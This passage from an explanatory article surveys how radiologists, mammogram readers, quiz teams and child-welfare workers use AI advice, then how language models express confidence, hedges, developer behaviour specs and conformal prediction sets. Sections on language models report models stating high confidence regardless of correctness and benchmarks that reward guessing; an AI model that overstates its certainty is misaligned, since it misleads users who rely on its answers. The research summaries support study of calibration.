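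Giving some radiologists the chance to earn a $120 bonus for accurate probabilities did not significantly change the effect of the AI. The stakes were still far lower than in a hospital, but the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a 2024 reanalysis of their data found that a radiologist's characteristics and initial skill did not predict how much the AI helped.

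### Under-weighting and double counting

Radiologists could make two different mistakes with the AI's probability. They could give it too little weight, or they could treat it as independent of their own reading when both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues describe the two mistakes with one equation:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds that the patient has the condition before seeing the AI's prediction. *L* is the likelihood ratio of that prediction, the number by which it should multiply the odds. An ideal radiologist has *b* = *d* = 1 and calculates *L* only from patients about whom she has the same information. If *b* is smaller than *d*, she under-weights the AI. If she calculates *L* from all patients, she double-counts the evidence that she and the AI share.

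Suppose 10% of patients have fluid in the lungs. A radiologist estimates one patient's chance at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and the AI estimates it at 50%. Among all patients, the AI's prediction raises the chance from 10% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 9. But the radiologist has already seen the shadow that influenced the AI, so suppose that among patients she would put at 20%, the same prediction only doubles the odds.

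| What the radiologist does | Calculation | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Combines the evidence correctly | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Gives the AI half its proper weight | 0.25 × √2 = 0.35 | 26% |
| Treats the AI as independent | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 | 69% |
| Makes both mistakes | 0.25 × √9 = 0.75 | 43% |

If she orders follow-up for anyone above 40%, she would have made the right decision without the AI. Under-weighting alone would not change that decision, because it moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, when *d* = 1, a person who makes only this mistake still gains from the AI. Someone who treats the evidence as independent can move their estimate too far or in the wrong direction. In the example, a radiologist who makes both mistakes orders an unnecessary follow-up.

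To tell these mistakes apart, the researchers needed to know what each radiologist thought before seeing the AI's prediction. In one part of the study, 33 radiologists judged each patient under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 judged 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers used the answers without AI as a measure of each radiologist's own information. They then estimated how much the AI's prediction should change that answer, first treating the two as independent evidence and then allowing for the overlap between them.

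The radiologists' answers best fitted a model in which they made both mistakes. These mistakes may also explain why uncertain predictions did harm. If few patients have a condition, a radiologist who treats a predicted probability of 50% as new evidence has a strong reason to suspect it, even though 50% looks neutral.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either a radiologist or the AI should usually decide alone, depending on the AI's prediction. They calculate that if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, it would be best to send many more cases to radiologists with AI assistance. Simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more could make the double counting worse.

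### Mammograms with suspicion scores

In a study of mammograms, wrong AI advice did considerable harm. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a Lunit program that marked suspicious areas scoring 10 or more out of 100.

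The program had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The readers detected a median of 71% of these 14 without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases with AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. But on 14 healthy cases that the program had wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

If readers had simply followed the program's marks, they would have wrongly recalled more of those healthy women, not fewer. Having AI may have made them more reluctant to recall anyone, or a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the program had marked two areas at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding without AI, but only two did so with it. A reader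 might well dismiss a mark scored 35% because the number seems low, although a 35% probability of cancer would be more than enough for a biopsy.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) can't show whether the scores had this effect, because nobody saw the marks without the scores. All readers also worked without AI first, so some changes may have come from reading the cases a second time. The program was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in normal screening. The paper acknowledges that the readers had little experience with AI, although they had plenty with mammograms.

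*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) had a more encouraging result. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without a program that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. Hall (2025) reports that discrimination was 4% higher with AI, with no clear difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. The radiologists spent more time looking at real lesions with AI, and according to RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, they seemed to adjust their reading to the AI's level of suspicion. This suggests they used the scores, but again no group saw the same marks without scores.

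Experience only partly protects against wrong advice. In an experiment described by Imaging Technology News (2023), wrong suggestions made mammogram readers less accurate at every level of expertise. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and for fewer than 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and about 46%. Less experienced doctors may also have more to gain from good advice. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), cites another recent study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. He advises doctors to form their own opinion before looking at the AI's output.

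### Quiz experts with several machines

Experts can also get conflicting advice from two machines. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams, and each team had two AI partners chosen from 16 built by different developers. The team agreed on an answer, saw each machine's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

Teams of people and machines did better than either alone, but when the people's and machines' answers differed, using the machine's confidence to choose between them was little better than chance. In one case, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One machine's answer was carbon, with 93% confidence, and the other's was nitrogen, with 87%. The team kept its original answer, nitrogen, which was correct. Different developers had produced the two scores in different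 ways, so the higher score was no reason to prefer carbon.

A machine's agreement with a team's first answer could be more misleading than a high confidence score. When that answer was wrong and one machine agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other machine's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

### Child-welfare workers with faulty scores

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20 that a program calculates from government records. Like a COMPAS score, it is a rank, not a probability. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is in the top three levels, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

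A technical fault made some of these scores wrong, often because the program counted past events as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the program was introduced. Most errors were small, but some moved a case into or out of the group that needed a supervisor's approval.

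The workers considered the program's advice but did not always follow it. They still investigated about 45% of all reports, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports that the recalculated scores placed in the highest-risk group. When the screen displayed an instruction to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise, they investigated 66% of cases, and 57% of those where the fault had wrongly triggered the instruction.

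Workers compensated better for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. These choices seem sensible, because after an investigation the agency offered services in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. When scores were too high, workers showed much less sign of compensating, except at the top of the scale.

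The workers may not have noticed the errors. They had heard the phone call and could read the full records, so they might have investigated the more serious cases whatever score the screen showed. The study had no comparison group that saw correct scores for the same cases. It also compared the workers' decisions mainly with the program's recalculated score, which is only an estimate of the risk to a child.

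It still provides evidence about real decisions with serious consequences, which the laboratory studies lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could check the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. Workers who have never done the job without a score may find it harder to tell when one is wrong.

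## Confidence in the answers of language models

The call workers in Allegheny County could read a report and its score separately, and believe one while doubting the other. A language model usually gives its answer and any sign of its confidence in the same text. If someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and it writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the answer sounds sure even though it includes no statement of confidence, because people rarely state a claim so plainly unless they believe it.

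The wording of an answer can determine whether people use it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

| Opening of the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
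| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on "I would answer it's", which states no confidence, as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's". All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so chance could explain the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", though not the difference between 4% and 96%.

### How often confident answers are right

A user can ask a language model to rate its confidence in an answer as a number, but recent tests suggest that this number is often a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) gave current models 161 questions that specialists find straightforward, about laboratory images such as plates of bacteria and diagrams of proteins. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "likely correct". Among answers rated 4 or 5, no model was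 right more than 30% of the time.

In seven of the nine models, answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest. The other two, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, rated more than 96% of their answers 4 or 5, so a user could learn almost nothing from the rating.

The best model answered only 26.5% of the questions correctly. A model that rates its confidence at 4 for every answer looks badly overconfident on a test this hard and well calibrated on an easy one, so these results don't show how well calibrated the same models are on everyday questions. The models also had to answer from the image alone. When they could use software to zoom in and measure, the best accuracy rose to about 66%, but the confidence test did not cover that version.

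Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six models on a much narrower task. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had each written a few sentences about happiness, and the models had to match the texts to the writers' ages and genders and state their confidence. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
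|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | about 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | about 0 |

The last column also includes three other versions of the task. A correlation of 1 would mean that confidence predicted correctness perfectly, and 0 that it did not predict it at all. Three models had negative correlations, meaning they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol looks well calibrated on average, but it was not more confident when it was right. The most confident of the six models was also the least accurate. Lee concludes that stated confidence was a better indicator of which model was answering than of whether the answer was right.

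Lee deliberately used texts with misleading styles. The 17-year-old wrote formally for a teacher, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. A model that associates formal writing with adults will be wrong about these texts and may be most confident where the style is most misleading. Negative correlations may therefore be rarer in ordinary use. Lee warns that three texts on one topic can't show how common the problem is.

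### Confidence in the model's own answers

Developers build a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after this further training, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The further training, together with the chat format, raised average accuracy from 68% to 73%, but the average expected calibration error of the models' answer probabilities rose from about 6 to 22 percentage points.

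The researchers then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with one of its four options as the answer, either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were more confident when the same answer appeared as their own, by an average of 18 points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high".

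Only one of the four options could be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. That is an average of about 50% to 79% per option, instead of 25%. The total was lower for answers attributed to the user, but still between about 135% and 243%.

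The bias may have a partly reasonable explanation. A model normally gives the answer it considers most likely, so having given an answer is some evidence that the answer is right. In this experiment that evidence was worthless, because the researchers had put both right and wrong answers into the model's reply. The multiple-choice test may therefore exaggerate the problem. But the researchers also found a difference on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options, and a check on GPT-5.2 showed gaps of 8 to 22 points.

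Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score. A person could do this by pasting the answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be correct. This reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it, since the totals are above 100%.

Asking a model for probabilities that must add up to 100% may help more. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied models that chose puzzle pieces from a person's description. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 53% of the time, but its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. When it was asked to divide 100% probability among all the available pieces, its average confidence in the chosen piece was 55%. The new scores were much better calibrated, but their discrimination, or ability to separate right choices from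 wrong ones, was 65%, about the same as that of the token probabilities.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and two other OpenAI researchers with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, argues that the usual way of testing models encourages overconfidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". This gives developers who want high scores a reason to train models that always guess.

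OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then expects a score of

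p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's probability of being right, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, and the two OpenAI models would score −51 and −4 per 100 questions.

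The argument explains why a model might answer when it should decline, but it doesn't fully explain why a model writes "95%" when a user asks for its confidence, because most benchmarks don't score that number. Another cause may lie in the second stage of training, where developers often score answers with a separate program called a reward model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that these programs often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not the answers are correct.

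Changing the penalty also gives the model no new information about which of its answers are wrong. If a model assigns the same confidence to its right and wrong answers, a higher confidence threshold will make it withhold both at the same rate.

### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can reward calibration directly. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT trained models to give an answer together with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward was

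o − (q − o)²

where *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% costs 0.24 on average, while stating 100% costs 0.40.

Giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, avoids the penalty but earns no reward. A model that states its confidence correctly earns p² on average, where p is the probability that its answer is right, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues reported that this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas training that rewarded only correct answers made calibration worse.

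Another method trains a separate estimator to judge a model's answers without changing them. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) collected answers from small open models, had them graded right or wrong, and trained a small addition to each model to predict the grade. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough for these estimators to beat simpler methods, such as asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The estimators also worked on subjects rare in the training examples, and gave lower scores to questions that had no answer.

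There is some evidence that untrained models already contain useful information about their accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) recorded a model's internal activity while it answered questions, without asking about confidence. A simple formula could use this activity to predict how often the model would answer each question correctly over repeated attempts, and its predictions were well calibrated. The pattern of activity that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that determined the model's stated confidence. Adjusting the internal activity brought the stated figures closer to the model's real accuracy.

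Kapoor and colleagues' results suggest that part of a language model's apparent ability to judge its own answers is an ability to recognize hard questions, which another model can learn just as well. They found that Mistral 7B could learn to judge the answers of LLaMA-2 7B better than LLaMA-2 7B could learn to judge its own. They also trained an estimator after replacing the models' real answers with unrelated wrong ones, so that it could learn only which questions were difficult. It still did surprisingly well, though not as well as an estimator trained on the real answers.

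### What readers believe

Even if a model has good information about its accuracy, readers may not get it from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information readers miss. In the study, 301 people read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

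People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. They were also worse than the models' internal scores at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers chose questions so that the models would have a wide range of confidence, which lowered accuracy to between 50% and 63%. People used to more reliable answers might have overestimated the accuracy for that reason alone. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the answers, so they had little except the wording to judge them by. A doctor reading an answer about her own specialty would depend less on the wording.

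In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the models' explanations and had the models begin them with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The answers were the same, so the improvement came from how the models presented them.

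Matching words to probabilities is hard because people and models can use the same words for different numbers. In a 2026 article in *npj Complexity*, Mayank Kejriwal and colleagues compared the probabilities that language models and people attach to words that express uncertainty. The models and people agreed on some words but not on others. For example, a model might use "likely" to mean 80% while a reader takes it to mean 65%. If that reader were 70% sure of a different answer, she would keep it when she should switch.

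Researchers at the University of Waterloo and University College London reported in 2026 that people also infer an AI's confidence from cues outside the text, such as its speed. A pause can be informative when a person is answering, because people often hesitate when they are unsure. But a chatbot may be slow because its servers are busy, or because the user chose a setting that makes it work longer on each question, which may well make its answers more accurate.

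### Whether hedges improve decisions

A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested hedges in an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately than people who saw the same advice without hedges. They seem to have been more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

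Hedges can help only if a model uses them in the right places. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people, who read recorded exchanges from the puzzle task. In each exchange, a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 picked one from a set of 24, many of which looked alike. The model was right in only about 36% of moves. Participants judged whether it had picked the right piece and said whether they would accept the move or do something else, such as ask for an explanation. Each participant saw one of five versions.

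| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

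The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. It counts accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one as a good decision. With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Hedges that appeared only on wrong moves helped people almost as much as seeing the board. But the researchers could place these hedges only because they knew which moves were wrong, and a real assistant doesn't have that information.

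The realistic version used a hedge whenever the model's belief was spread widely enough over different pieces. It did not improve on the description alone. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so participants could learn almost nothing from a hedge about whether a move was right. When a right move was hedged, 49% of people accepted it, compared with 87% when they saw the same move without a hedge.

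Part of the problem is that the models' uncertainty hardly changed as they made more errors. When the researchers gave them more pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%. The models often assigned high confidence to one of the similar pieces instead of dividing it among them, so a hedge based on uncertainty will miss such errors.

Hedges are even harder to use well when a model is usually right. On the full set of puzzle moves, a rule that hedged the more uncertain half would have caught roughly 60% of the errors but also hedged about 45% of the right answers. If an assistant with the same ability to recognise its errors gave 100 answers and 90 were right, it would hedge six of the ten wrong answers and about 40 of the right ones. Only 13% of the hedged answers would be wrong, compared with 7% of the others. Someone who rejected every hedged answer would lose about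 40 right answers to avoid six wrong ones, although checking the hedged answers might still be worthwhile if errors have serious consequences.

Numerical confidence scores have also had mixed results. Kapoor and colleagues asked 181 people to take a multiple-choice exam with the help of a small language model. Participants followed the model's advice more often when a calibrated confidence score was high, and mostly ignored randomly generated scores. But the calibrated scores mainly helped the people who did worst on the exam, and had less effect on average accuracy. The researchers call the study preliminary.

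The quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* seldom used confidence scores to revise their answers. An observer watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for their revisions. Teams based about 55% of revisions on agreement between the machines, 35% on their own knowledge, and 2.2% on confidence scores. They were right 52.3% of the time when they followed the scores, compared with 92.4% when they used their own knowledge. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because teams may have turned to the scores only when they had no better basis for an answer.

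The players had good reason to be wary. In one game, after the beginning of a question about a man with a large head and a multicoloured top hat, a machine answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team stopped the machine from answering on its own for the rest of the game. In another game, a team first agreed with a machine that was 95% confident, then switched to the answer of a second machine, which was 80% confident, because its explanation quoted the question. The second machine was right. Players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations, but this isn't a safe rule either, because other features, such as coherent reasoning, were better signs that an answer was correct.

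### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, under which Claude should be calibrated. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and should not express a belief with "more or less confidence than it actually has". It should also avoid unnecessary caveats.

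The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. It says they should normally use everyday language and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. The first version, from 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

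The Model Spec's ranking fits the evidence that hedging can prevent a mistake when an answer is wrong but can lead people to reject an answer that is right. It conflicts, however, with the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise, which give a confident wrong answer the same score as no answer. A model trained to follow the Model Spec may therefore fall in the benchmark rankings.

Anthropic's standard is harder to apply because it is unclear what confidence a model "actually has". In the puzzle experiment, GPT-4.1's token probabilities implied 97% confidence in its choices, while its stated beliefs implied 55% confidence in the same choices. Even if a model had a single internal confidence level and reported it faithfully, it could still be overconfident.

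OpenAI prefers everyday language, but a reader may take "likely" to mean something quite different from what the model's developers intended. Percentages would remove that ambiguity, but they could make things worse if the model's numbers are badly calibrated, because "90%" looks like a measurement. Neither document specifies how often an answer that begins with "I think" should be right. A developer could collect such answers, check how many are correct and publish the figure, so that users would know what the phrase means when that model uses it.

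## Alternatives to a percentage

A machine can convey uncertainty without giving a percentage or a phrase like "I think". It can list several possible answers, draw the possible outcomes as dots, put the case in a named category, mark the doubtful parts of its answer, or give no answer. Developers usually compute these displays from the same scores they would use for a percentage, so the displays add no information about which answers are wrong. They help only if people use the information better in these forms than as a percentage.

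### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of every answer the machine can't rule out. The plant app might show "poison oak or blackberry" instead of "poison oak (48%)". Developers usually build these lists with conformal prediction, a method that lets them choose how often the lists contain the right answer, say 80% of the time.

The method has four steps:

1. The developer collects photographs with known answers that the app did not see in training. Real tests use hundreds or thousands, but nine are enough for an example.
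2. She records the percentage the app gave to the correct plant in each photograph, whichever plant it ranked first. Suppose these are 95, 92, 88, 80, 77, 65, 52, 30 and 10.
3. She chooses a cut-off. With *n* photographs and an acceptable error rate α, it is the *k*th highest of these percentages, where *k* is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For an error rate of 20%, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth highest percentage is 30.
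4. For each new photograph, the app lists every plant that gets at least 30%.

The earlier photograph, with 77% for poison oak, 17% for blackberry and 6% for maple, produces a list of one. A photograph with 48%, 40% and 12% produces a list of two, so a longer list means more doubt.

If a new photograph comes from the same source as the nine test photographs, the percentage the app gives its correct plant is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being in the top eight, and so of reaching the cut-off. This works even if the app's percentages are badly calibrated, although poor scores lead to longer lists. For 90% lists, the cut-off falls to 10%, and the two photographs produce lists of two and three plants. For 95% lists, the developer would need at least 19 test photographs, because with only nine the app would have to list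 every plant for every photograph.

The 80% is an average and may not hold for a particular photograph. Suppose 80 of 100 photographs are sharp and 20 are blurred, and the list contains the right plant for 72 of the sharp ones and 8 of the blurred ones. The overall rate is 80%, but the rate for blurred photographs is only 40%.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe the guarantee as applying to each individual case. Specialists can also word it misleadingly, as when *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a 95% list containing diseases B and D means "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the test cases, so it can fail in a different hospital, just as calibration can.

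A list reminds people that there are alternatives and has no number beside each answer to misread, but it doesn't show which answer is more likely. The app lists "poison oak or blackberry" whether the percentages are 48 and 40 or 65 and 31. A hiker who wants to avoid a rash can stay away from the plant in both cases, but a doctor who sees "scar or cancer" can't compare the risk of cancer with her threshold for a biopsy. Hullman and colleagues cite research showing that lists are best for people who want to guard against the worst possibility. Some clinicians have said they would use a list to rule out dangerous conditions before treatment, but a 95% list can leave out the right diagnosis one time in 20.

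### Experiments with lists

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. One group had no help. Another always saw the machine's three most likely answers, in no particular order. A third saw conformal lists, which varied in length but contained the right answer about as often as the three-answer lists did.

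People with conformal lists were the most accurate on all three tasks. On the emotion task they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those with three-item lists. The machine alone was more accurate than either group on this task (67.2%) and on the task with names.

The conformal lists helped most when they had only one item. A one-item list shows the machine's best answer, which the three-item lists did not identify. People may have benefited from seeing that answer rather than from learning how unsure the machine was. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because no group saw the best answer with a percentage.

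Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, did include such a group. (This is not the team that studied income guesses.) Each of 600 participants labelled 16 pictures from 1,000 possible labels. Depending on their group, they saw no advice, the machine's top answer with a percentage, its top ten answers with percentages, or a conformal list ordered by confidence, without percentages. Three quarters of the pictures had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost.

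| Pictures | No advice | Top answer with percentage | Top ten with percentages | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted and hard, lists of about 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted and hard, lists of about 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |
| All pictures | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |

People did best with conformal lists on the first group of hard pictures. The machine's top answer was wrong for all of these, but the lists contained the right answer for nine in ten. On distorted pictures that were easy for the machine, people did better with a single answer and its percentage (90% right) than with a list (80%). The small overall advantage of lists therefore depends on how many hard pictures the researchers included. Users of a machine that is usually right might do better with a percentage.

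*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that lists of possible answers usually made people more accurate but could widen the gap in accuracy between groups in the data. The gap was larger when the researchers made the lists contain the right answer equally often for every group. One likely reason is that groups for which the machine is less accurate then need longer lists, which are less helpful.

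### Making people choose from the list

In the experiments above, people could ignore the list. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether that freedom makes people more accurate. The 2,751 participants sorted pictures into 16 categories. Some had to choose from the list, while others could select "Other" and give a different answer. Working alone, people were right 76% of the time and the machine 85%. Those who had to choose from the list were consistently more accurate than those who could answer outside it.

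According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), people seldom gained from being free to choose an answer outside the list. Suppose the list contains the right answer in 95 of 100 cases. If people wrongly reject the list in four of those 95 and find the right answer themselves in one of the other five, they get three fewer answers right than if they had kept to the list.

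When people must choose from the list, their accuracy is the share of lists that contain the right answer multiplied by the share of those lists from which they pick it. Shorter lists are easier to choose from but leave out the right answer more often. For example, if 95% of lists contain the right answer and people pick it from 85% of those, their accuracy is 81%. If shorter lists contain it only 90% of the time but people pick it from 92% of those, their accuracy is 83%. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore look for the setting at which people are most accurate, instead of deciding in advance that 95% of lists should contain the right answer.

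*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a wildfire-fighting game. The machine scored each possible move, and players could choose only from moves with scores close to the best. The lists of allowed moves had no conformal guarantee. In a study of 1,600 people, players with restricted choices scored about 30% higher than players without help and over 2% higher than the machine alone. They achieved this complementarity even though the machine was much better at the game than unaided people.

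The restriction would be harder to defend in a clinic. If the right diagnosis were missing from the list, the doctor could not enter it even if she was certain. She may also have information that the machine lacks, such as the patient's history, so she would probably notice a missing answer more often than volunteers who had the same picture as the machine.

### Frequencies and dots

A frequency states a chance as a count, such as "26 of 100 patients". In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students puzzles like the one about the disease and the positive test. Students reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the puzzles used percentages and 46% of the time when they used counts. Counting one true positive against about 50 false ones makes it much easier to see that most positive results are false. But these puzzles included the base rate and the error rates, which machine advice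 seldom includes.

In *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), Matthew Kay and colleagues used dots to show how uncertain a bus's arrival time is. Their display splits the forecast into, for example, 20 equally likely arrival times and draws a dot for each. If three dots are before the eight-minute mark, someone who will reach the stop in eight minutes has a 15% chance of missing the bus. The same person can count the dots again for six or ten minutes, whereas a single percentage gives the chance for only one of these times. In an experiment, people's estimates of these chances varied slightly less with dots than with a smooth curve, which gave about 1.15 times the variance.

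In 2018 Michael Fernandes and colleagues tested whether dots also improved decisions. Participants decided when to catch a bus, and their pay depended on the result. With 50 dots they earned an average of 97% of the best possible payoff, five percentage points more than people who were shown no information about uncertainty. Dots also did better than sentences that gave the chance of the bus arriving at a certain time or later. The sentences worked better with some probabilities than with others, which suggests that a designer who has to choose one percentage may pick the wrong one for the user's decision.

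Dots help people who are confused by a forecast like a 30% chance of rain, because each dot stands for one possible outcome. But a display of 20 dots can't show a 1% risk, so users may think the event is impossible. A diagnosis has no range of times to plot, although a designer could show a score of 26% by colouring 26 of 100 small human figures. If nobody had tested the score, this picture would be worse than a percentage, because it would make an untested number look like a count of real patients.

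### Named categories

Some products replace the score with a few named categories. This avoids the false precision of distinguishing 85.8% from 87%, and nobody can mistake "intermediate" for an exact probability. *Real world evidence supports robustness of AI categories for screening mammography* (Haslam, 2023) presents the developer's own data on a program with four levels of suspicion. The data cover 519,281 mammograms from 151 American clinics.

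| Level | Share of mammograms | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | about 25% | 0.19 | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Low | about 50% | 0.61 | 9.8% | 0.6% |
| Intermediate | about 20% | 4.58 | 17.7% | 2.6% |
| High | about 5% | 72.38 | 33.7% | 21.5% |

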